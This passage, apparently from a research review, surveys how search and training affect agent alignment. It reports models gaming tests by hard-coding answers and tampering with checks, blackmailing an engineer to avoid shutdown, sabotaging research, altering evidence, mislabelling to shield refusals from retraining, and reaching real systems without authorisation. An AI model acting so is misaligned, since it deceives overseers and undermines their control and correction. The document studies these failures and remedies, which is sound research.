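*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) documents a clear case of a search acting on a bad output. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a specification and visible tests. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked in combination.

One task was to write a C compiler. The search software, AIDE, builds a tree of programs and keeps extending the one that does best on the visible tests. The agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it over the genuine compiler, which was also in the tree.

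Zhao and colleagues call any gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but when they classified the programs, outright exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked individually but not in combination. For this reason, one database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. That is mainly a failure of competence, so the size of the gap doesn't measure misconduct.

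A large gap also appeared without selection. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods, including one that revises a single program and returns the last version. For OpenAI's Codex, the gap was largest under a method that keeps the best-scoring version so far, while tree search gave the best hidden scores. For OpenCode, another agent, the gap was largest under tree search. More search steps didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. The choice of search method mattered less than the model's capability.

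Evolutionary search has similar problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Such exploits still appeared after another model had checked the experiment's design for known loopholes. Evolutionary search can also keep building on a bad output, whereas a best-of-N selector picks it only once. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if a program with an inflated score becomes the parent of many later programs, the exploit can spread through the whole collection.

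It is often unclear whether the model did anything it knew to be wrong. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a search was run for rules about which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The evaluator didn't check that programs stayed within their memory budget, and the search found one that exploited this. In a second case, the search found a similar exploit in code that was supposed to stay locked, but the standard prompt never mentioned the markers that set off the editable code. Some exploits are closer to overfitting. *AIChilles* (2026) describes programs that scored well on a few benchmark workloads by relying on patterns specific to them, and judges the original human-written program more robust.

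### Selecting every action in an agent's run

In the earlier ten-step example, selection at every step could make a rare sequence of actions about a million times as likely. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) checked whether anything like this happens to real agents. They used one-step lookahead: on each turn, an agent proposed four or eight commands, and a stronger model picked the one most likely to make genuine progress. They tested two agents on 89 tasks, with four attempts at each.

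Success rates rose from 73.3% to about 77% for K2-Horizon, the larger agent, and from 47.5% to as much as 55.2% for the smaller Qwen3.6. Runs took 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selector avoided commands that had already failed.

Cheating did not increase with selection. A judge checked all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, such as edited tests or copied reference solutions, and found 4 cases in 430 attempts without selection (0.9%) and 13 in 1,870 with selection (0.7%). Honesty may have improved for one agent, Qwen3.6. On 36 of the harder tasks, 69% of its runs without selection claimed more than its own checks had shown, and that share was 19 points lower with eight candidates per turn. K2-Horizon's share was 28% without selection and hardly changed.

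This is good evidence that step-by-step search doesn't have to make conduct worse. With so few cases, though, the true rate of cheating under selection could be anywhere between about a quarter and a little over twice the original rate. The judge came from the same model family as one of the two selectors, and it didn't check failed attempts for cheating. Both selectors were more capable than the agents they supervised, and Bhandari and colleagues didn't test a weaker selector, which might have had more trouble telling a shortcut from real progress.

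## Does alignment training need agentic examples?

A good selector can protect users from some bad outputs, but an agent that samples one action at a time depends on what the model learned in training. Developers can add safety training with tools and long tasks, which makes sense if agent loops lead to situations that earlier training didn't cover. They can also teach principles through chats and documents and rely on the model to apply them when it has tools, which fits the character view.

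Anthropic has made the fullest comparison of these approaches, using tests it published in 2025. The tests are fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to do something seriously wrong. In the best known, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Other scenarios give the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

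### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, since nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction.

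Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour fits this account. It sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character. But it also sabotaged the research fairly often when it was called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misalignment kept falling during further reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. However, the runs they describe used training environments aimed at harmlessness, so these results can't rule out that training for coding or other abilities contributed to the problem.

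### Copying good actions and learning the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried training on scenarios like the tests. They generated thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model's average rate of misaligned actions on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

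They then changed the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt while generating the transcripts, such as to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without being told to. The AI had behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best version reduced misalignment to about 3%.

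Their most efficient data contained no agentic examples, only chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model discusses the risks but declines to choose a threshold, leaving that to the people responsible for the grid.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
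|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

This success depended far more on the quality of the answers than on whether the examples looked like the tests. In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of Claude's constitution more closely. Without that step, training on the chat examples left misalignment at 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

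The advice data also did better outside the three tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either amount of test-like data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Training on a test can therefore make the test a worse guide to how a model behaves elsewhere.

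These results support the carry-over view more than the coverage view, but many of the dilemmas posed a choice close to the one the agent faces in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated the dilemmas from a description of the behaviour they were worried about, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. In many of them, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight. The study is therefore strong evidence that good conduct can carry over from chat to tools, but weaker evidence that it carries over to unrelated ethical problems. Training on advice about oversight might not stop an agent from tampering with the login tests after thirty failed patches.

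### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how the model predicts AIs will behave before training it to chat. They started with a base model, which has had only the first stage of training on text, and trained it on documents that Claude had written about its constitution. Some imitated blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and others were stories about AIs behaving well. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chats. A large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

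Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none was written to address blackmail. Their narration gave the character's reasons and emotions as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

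A different experiment suggests that broader training coverage helps. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness had mostly used chats in which a user makes a harmful request. The researchers left the user's messages unchanged but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools and was still talking to a person, but its results on the agentic tests improved faster, by a small but significant margin. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tools.

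Coverage and principles seem to complement each other here. Claude 4's training lacked coverage of agentic settings, but Anthropic largely closed this gap, at least on these tests, without examples of agents resisting blackmail. Sonnet 4 could already use tools, so the new data only had to change how it used them.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Their experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why the methods work. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but the researchers say this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

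### Why OpenAI's documents did less

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on extra documents about AI. Documents about aligned behaviour reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and documents about misaligned behaviour raised them. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. OpenAI has since got a much weaker result from a similar idea.

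OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested alignment midtraining on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Midtraining is an extra stage between the first training on text and the later stages. One version of the model trained on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, a second trained on a similar set in which they choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

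The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst.
- On most chat tests, the two sets of documents led to similar scores, which were as good as or better than those of the version without them.
- On agentic tests, which included secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks, the three versions had no significant difference in their average scores.

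Oddly, documents about misaligned AIs sometimes improved the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could then learn good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. They might also make the model better at recognising tests.

The choice of tests explains part of the difference from Anthropic's result. Blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly beat the misaligned ones, and both clearly beat using no documents. The two companies' results therefore partly agree on blackmail, and OpenAI's negative result comes mostly from tests of other conduct.

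The later training also differed, because OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Its model therefore never practised the behaviour they described. Li and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that this practice matters. They trained two Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles and then on single-turn chats that demonstrated them. The rate of misaligned actions in agentic tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the chats alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

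Anthropic's document experiments included some of this practice, because the ordinary chats contained a small amount of safety data. Its tests of whether the gains survive reinforcement learning also included harmlessness training, while OpenAI trained its model on mathematics and code. Anthropic's gains may therefore have been easier to preserve.

The content of the documents could matter too. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs choosing between a good and a bad action and included some of their reasons. Anthropic's corpus also discussed a whole constitution from many angles. To test the value of explanations, Li and colleagues started with five rules and added either the reasons for them or more detailed subrules. Both additions improved conduct in agentic tests, but reasons worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In one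 Qwen model, this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time at the scale of OpenAI's model, so their relative importance is unknown. A Google DeepMind team provides some independent evidence from Gemini 3 Flash. Training on single-turn chats, mostly advice on difficult situations, improved the model's conduct on all four of the team's alignment tests, two of which were agentic. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Such damage can make conduct look better, because a model that can no longer call tools can't misuse them.

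The team's early chat data included many examples of the model asking for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification even on questions such as "What is 1+1?" Carry-over can therefore spread a good behaviour to situations where it doesn't belong.

### Where chat training falls short

In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), a model learned to reward hack in production training environments and then became misaligned more generally. Standard chat-based safety training fixed the misalignment in chat but not in agentic tasks. According to Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, more diverse safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

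This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's later success with chat advice. Claude Sonnet 4 seems mainly to have lacked guidance about agentic dilemmas, whereas this model had been rewarded for cheating on tasks. Chat examples may be better at supplying missing guidance than at undoing learned behavior. The advice data also contained carefully rewritten ethical reasoning, which standard safety data may not. Training a reward-hacking model on the advice data would help separate these explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

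Safety learned from agentic examples may not carry over to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated one that ignored safety. Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on tasks seen in training, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks, because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. For example, deleting a file is harmless in a temporary folder but may be disastrous in a customer database.

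More training on some tasks may therefore leave the same problem in the tasks it omits. This is a reason to teach something more general than a list of safe actions, though the result doesn't show that written principles would solve the problem.

### When rewards for the task erode alignment

Developers also need to train agents to do useful work, and this training can undo earlier safety training. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless factual questions with a search tool, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting.

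In ordinary use, the models refused harmful requests about as often after the training as before it. Qwen's refusal score, for example, went from 91.8% to 92.5%. But when a simple trigger made the models search before they could refuse, the safety of their search queries fell by up to about 69% relative to the original models, and they often made several harmful searches in a row. Again, refusal in text did not carry over to tool calls, and a test of refusals alone would have missed the change.

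Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours queries that closely match the question because they usually help to find the answer. A model trained this way turns a harmful request into a harmful query, whereas the original model would more often search for something safer, such as the legal consequences. Training gradually moved the models' internal state at the start of a query in a direction associated with harmful searches. Penalising movement in that direction restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy, so learning to search doesn't have to make a model less safe.

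Reward and conduct conflict more directly in Shen's *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026). Shen built tasks that an agent could complete within the rules but could earn more reward on by breaking them. In one, the agent completed computing jobs with a limited number of external requests, and the prompt always stated the limit. Exceeding it got more real work done, so the reward measured the work accurately but did not account for the limit.

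Shen trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on several such tasks. One version received only the task reward, while another lost 1 point from its reward if it broke a rule at any time during a run. The table gives results for the task with external requests. A profitable violation is one that earns more than any run within the rules could.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
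|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Runs with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under a tight allowance (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a larger allowance (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained only on the task reward had become more capable, since it also did more work when the larger allowance permitted the extra requests. A developer who measured only the work would see steady progress. Even when tasks with a conflict made up only a quarter of the training, profitable violations reached 97.9% on this task after 128 updates.

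A penalty deters tampering only if the expected penalty exceeds the extra reward from tampering. Suppose an honest login fix earns 0.7, because one visible test is faulty, and tampering with the tests earns 1. The highest-reward policy is then honest only if the expected penalty is more than 0.3. A penalty of 1 is enough if the checker always detects tampering, but not if it detects only a quarter of cases. Shen's environments recorded every violation, which is easier for a request limit than for deception or a breach of privacy.

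The penalty also reduced violations on tasks that weren't in the training. In 32 new tasks, the rules about evidence changed while the agent was working. The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of runs without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward alone. This result is more hopeful for agentic examples than the experiments with safe teachers, although it comes from a single small model. Adding the penalty after the model had learned to break the rules only partly helped, so it may be better to include it from the start.

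Rewards can erode alignment in chat as well. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models on the simulated approval of users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as a life coach, but more in two other settings. Most existing safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful.

Not all training for usefulness has this effect. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), tool-using agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. This may be because the agents rarely had to act unsafely to be more helpful, whereas Shen's tasks were designed so that breaking the rules was always an advantage.

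### What still went wrong in summer 2026

Anthropic's methods made its original blackmail tests much less useful for finding faults in newer models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for new scenarios in which Claude and other companies' models behave badly. They ran most scenarios 20 times per model. Because they had adjusted the scenarios until some models failed, the failure rates don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use or which company's models are safest.

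In one scenario, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model sabotaged it secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 openly blocked or altered it without permission in 13 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did in 5. In another scenario, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself. Opus 4.6 altered records that could serve as evidence in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 1. In a third, Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs. In a separate run, Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee do something similar after its own messages were blocked.

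The clearest failure occurred without tools or a long run. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, that model had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When told that the opposite label would be used that way, it gave the wrong label in 3.3% of cases. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

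This is a problem for the idea that good principles are enough. The judge seems to have applied its values dishonestly in a new setting, although Claude's constitution would have allowed it to decline the task. Even with an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases. Teaching a model to value something may not teach it what to do when that value conflicts with honesty or oversight. But the transcripts concerned subjects related to Claude models' values, such as mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, so the rates would probably be lower for other material.

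Low rates of misbehaviour on the older tests may also be partly misleading. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, so some of its good behaviour in the original scenario seems to depend on recognising a test.

In a September 2026 review, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real.

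The review also reports that Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left some of its agentic training environments out of the final training of Mythos 5. In these environments, a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. An agent stuck on the login fault would learn to stop and say so. Anthropic left the environments out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy.

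Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of alignment environments. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 for the midway version, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on the broader set. Anthropic didn't compare this with training on an equal amount of chat advice, so the result shows that the added environments can help but not that alignment examples have to be agentic.

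## Training and selection methods fitted to deployment

Anthropic's researchers used their own judgment to choose extra training environments for Mythos 5. Developers could instead collect training situations from the model's own runs, as DAgger does, an approach based on imitation-learning theory. Based on the theory of selection, they could also train the model for the search it will be part of, or make the selector more cautious. All three methods require developers to know something about the deployed procedure in advance.

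### DAgger for language-model agents

Li and colleagues trained bug-fixing agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They kept DAgger's main steps, with the teacher labelling every turn. On each turn, they ran either the teacher's action or the student's, choosing at random but picking the student's more often in later rounds.

The closest alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the whole run and the teacher grades every token. The grade is the log of the teacher's probability for that token minus the log of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Averaged over the student's output, the grade is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so training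 moves the student closer to the teacher in situations the student reaches. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out teachers that return only text. The student also learns little at first if most of its runs fail early.

The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved. All the agents used one scaffold, OpenHands.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
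|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores measure competence and are used here only to compare the methods. DAgger beats on-policy distillation by 3.9 points (about 18 tasks) for the smaller student and 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) for the larger. The version in which the teacher finishes the run, which resembles the remedy Lauffer and colleagues tested, gained only 1.1 points. Reinforcement learning used a much smaller set of tasks, so its low scores are less informative.

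A second measurement supports the covariate-shift explanation. Li and colleagues had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and measured its average per-token KL divergence from the teacher. With copying, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, so more training on the teacher's own runs eventually made the student less like the teacher in the situations the student got into. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

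The method requires one teacher action per turn, even on turns the student takes. For alignment, the quality of the teacher's labels is a bigger concern. Menon and colleagues found that several strong models continued a drift that a weaker model had begun. If the student has already tampered with a login test, the teacher might therefore continue the tampering when it labels the next turn, and the student would learn to do the same. Running the tests can expose a bad patch, but detecting misconduct requires a separate check.

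### Correcting the step that went wrong

One such check is to tell the model what it did wrong, collect a better action, and remove the hint before training. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, did this with a model that controls simulated household robots. In one task, the robot has to put a peach from the fridge on a dirty plate, and doing it safely means wiping the plate first and closing the fridge afterwards. The training data come from the model's own unsafe runs:

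1. The simulator's rules flag a violation, either before a dangerous action or after the task ends with a hazard left behind.
2. A second model, the critic, identifies the step responsible and writes short feedback.
3. The software restores the simulator to that step, and the first model proposes a new action with the feedback in its prompt.
4. The software deletes the feedback, which leaves a safe action y⁺ and an unsafe action y⁻ for the same history h.
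5. Another model discards pairs in which the safe action depends on facts that only the feedback revealed.

The model first trains briefly on the safe actions, then on the pairs, by minimising

−log σ( b × [ log( π(y⁺ | h) / π_ref(y⁺ | h) ) − log( π(y⁻ | h) / π_ref(y⁻ | h) ) ] )

Here π_ref is the model before training on pairs, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safe action gains probability relative to the unsafe one. Both actions follow the same history, so no other difference between the two runs can affect the comparison.

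The model safely completed 9 of 32 test tasks, up from 1, while its total completions fell from 21 to 19. It still left or caused a hazard in the other 10 tasks it completed. Training on whole safe and unsafe runs, without matching them at a single step, produced no safe completions.

Most of the improvement came from training on the safe actions alone. A model trained only on these completed 7 of the 32 tasks safely. On 147 tasks with an extra object in the scene, it completed 34.7% safely, compared with 35.5% with the pairs and 5.1% before training. The pairs helped more on a separate measure of how many hazards the model dealt with. Task completion on the 147 tasks fell from 89.9% to 81.9% with the full method.

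The trained model runs without a critic, but training it requires rules that detect violations and an environment that software can restore exactly. Software could restore a copy of the website's repository, but not a live database or an email already sent. For irreversible hazards, Lee and colleagues suggest collecting the data in simulation or stopping the action before it runs.

Agents that search for information need a different kind of correction, because a harmful request can turn into a series of searches that each look harmless. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used tree search to find runs that ended badly. It located the first risky step and some later ones, had the model write a safer version of each, and trained on the resulting pairs along with 8,000 ordinary questions.

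For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests fell from 52.1% to 18.0%. Having another model block unsafe searches lowered it only to 43.5%, and removing unsafe documents only to 45.4%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 28.4% to 35.3%, probably because the training mix included ordinary questions. A version that trained only on final answers was less safe than one that also corrected the steps before them.

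Part of the gain may come from searching less, since the average number of steps on one set of harmful requests fell from about 5.0 to 2.6. The trained model still gave harmful answers to 23.2% of the requests that used jailbreak techniques.

The case for using a model's own runs is weaker because Shen and colleagues also got an improvement with another model's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs they had collected from Qwen, and its harmful rate fell from 27.3% to 14.6%. Another model's mistakes may be similar enough to a model's own to learn from, at least when both models use the same scaffold.

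### Changing the scaffold along with the model

The methods so far leave the scaffold unchanged. *SafeEvolve* describes a loop that changes both the scaffold and the model. The editable parts of the scaffold are a safety prompt and a collection of written skills, such as treating the contents of a web page as evidence, not instructions. After a batch of runs, a strong model studies the failures and proposes an edit to one part. The software then runs the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks and keeps the edit only if the average reward rises by a set margin without a loss of safety or usefulness. The agent's model also trains inside the scaffold, first on successful runs and then by reinforcement learning.

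The experiments included frozen models, so readers can see how much the scaffold contributed. The table covers Qwen3.5-4B on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that take several steps to carry out.

| | Harm score | Harmful requests refused | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and scaffold | 56.5 | 29.0% | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 63.8 | 25.1% | 85.3 |
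| New skills, model unchanged | 16.8 | 77.0% | 77.5 |
| New skills and trained model | 12.3 | 83.8% | 71.3 |

The written skills accounted for most of the reduction in the harm score. Training the model as well cut that score by another 4.5 points but also lowered the benign-task score by 6.2 points. For a second model, Qwen3-4B, the skills alone lowered the harm score from 35.0 to 15.2. Adding training left it at 15.5 and made the model more useful on benign tasks.

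This is encouraging for developers who control the scaffold, since they can read, test and reverse an edit to a written skill. But the main results keep the scaffold in place, so they don't show whether the model itself has become safer, or how much protection would remain if a user deleted the skills.

The skills also don't suit every model. When the researchers gave the skills from Qwen3.5-4B to other models without further training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little, perhaps because it couldn't follow them, and a 4-billion-parameter model gained the most. An 8-billion-parameter model became safer but sometimes completed fewer tasks when web pages or files contained hostile instructions.

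### Training for the best of many draws

Ordinary training can make a model worse at search. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning and tested it on programming contests. Its chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training had made the model's answers more alike, so extra attempts added less.

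InfAlign adapted the reward to the deployed procedure, and later methods often aim directly at pass@N, the probability that at least one of N draws succeeds. If one draw succeeds with probability s, then

pass@N = 1 − (1 − s)^N

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, treat search as an operation on the policy, similar to T(π). They weight each training example by how much a small rise in s would improve the result after search. For reinforcement learning with pass@N, the weight is the slope of the pass@N formula, N × (1 − s)^(N−1). Training for a single draw gives every example a weight of 1. The table shows the weight at N = 64.

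| Success with one draw (s) | Success with 64 draws | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 60 |
| 1% | 47.4% | 34 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.08 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | below 10⁻¹⁷ |

Training therefore concentrates on problems the model almost never solves. Once one draw in ten succeeds, training does almost nothing to improve the other nine.

In two experiments, training models for multiple draws raised their success rate over many draws but lowered it for a single draw. After fine-tuning for 64 draws, Mistral-7B solved 67.6% of mathematics problems within 64 draws, compared with 59.8% after standard fine-tuning, but its single-draw success rate fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained Gemma 2 for eight draws. Its success rate over 16 draws rose from 42.6% to 48.4%, while its single-draw rate fell from 22.2% to 20.7%.

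Training for several draws doesn't have to make single-draw results worse. Walder and Karkhanis improved both single-draw and multi-draw results by varying the number of draws they trained for as training went on. In one of two protein-design tests by Ousherovitch and Tewari, training for several draws also improved single-draw results, because standard training had settled on a mediocre kind of protein.

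A toy problem from Walder and Karkhanis shows why the best policy for search can produce more failures per draw than the best policy for a single draw. The policy draws a number x from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and can adjust only the curve's centre. The reward is x² if x lies between 0 and 1, and zero if x is above 1. With one draw, the best centre is about 0.86, and roughly 8% of draws exceed 1. If only the best of eight draws counts, the best centre is about 0.97, and nearly 40% of draws exceed 1. These failures barely reduce the reward, because one of the eight draws usually lands just below 1.

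Their training method rewards failed draws for the same reason. With n draws in a batch, c of them correct, and a target of the best k, a correct draw gets a reward of k/n. A failed draw gets

(k/n) × [ 1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bracket is the chance that a random group containing the failed draw also contains a correct one. With 16 draws, 4 of them correct, and k = 8, a correct draw gets 0.5 and a failed one about 0.47. With k = 1 the failed draw would get nothing.

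Suppose that some failures are patches that tamper with the login tests, and that the training reward catches all of them. Training for 64 draws would hardly reduce tampering once a tenth of the model's patches were honest fixes. That does no harm as long as a selector as good as the training reward chooses which patch the user gets. But if a product takes only one draw from the same model, the user gets tampered patches at whatever rate training left them. This is a prediction from the mathematics, since these experiments measured success at mathematics, coding and protein design and did not measure conduct.

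*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce varied candidates by splitting the reward into parts, such as one for each test a program should pass. The model writes several candidates in one response. The software then samples several sets of random weights for the parts, scores the best candidate under each set, and rewards the whole response with the average score. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, standard training did better with one draw, but the new method overtook it as the number of draws grew. Inside an evolutionary search, the resulting model also solved problems that neither method had solved with 30 candidates. According to the paper, the method gives up some single-draw success and is meant for systems with search.

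Random weights cause trouble when one part of the reward is for conduct. Suppose an honest login patch scores 0.7 for passing tests and 1 for honesty, while a tampered patch scores 1 for tests and 0 for honesty. If the weights are random and add up to 1, the tampered patch scores higher whenever the tests get more than about 77% of the weight, which happens 23% of the time. A response that contains both patches then earns more than one that contains only honest patches, so training favours including a tampered one. In the paper's maze task, one part of the reward was for avoiding lava, and random weights sometimes make that part count for almost nothing.

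Developers could avoid this by separating the two goals. They could reward the best draw for solving the task but penalise misconduct in every draw:

E[ highest task reward among N draws ] − c × E[ share of the N draws with misconduct ]

The first term keeps the variety that search needs. If c is large enough, the second term discourages misconduct even when other draws succeed. Like the penalty in Shen's experiments, the second term still depends on detecting the misconduct.

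None of this extends easily to agents. Ousherovitch and Tewari's weights depend on a formula that links a single draw to the final result, and they warn that such a formula may not exist for complex agentic systems. They also leave tree search to future work.

### A more cautious selector

Developers can also change the selector without changing the model. Best-of-N chooses the top-ranked response regardless of the margin, so it prefers a score of 0.91 to 0.90 just as it prefers 0.91 to 0.50, even though the smaller difference is more likely to be an error.

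Huang and colleagues first prove that no selector can avoid all the damage. They compare the model with a good policy π* and measure how well the model covers that policy's responses by

C = Σ π*(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x)

If π* always gives one response that the model produces one time in a hundred, C is 100. Any method that works from the model's samples and a selector with an average squared error of ε² will, on some problems, fall short of π* by at least ¼ × √(C × ε²). With C = 100 and ε² = 0.001, this bound is about 0.08 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-N can match the best possible order of loss only if N is well chosen and no response is far more likely under π* than under the model.

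Their alternative penalises the selector for moving far from the model's own probabilities. In its simplest form, it looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ score ] − (β/2) × Σ π(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

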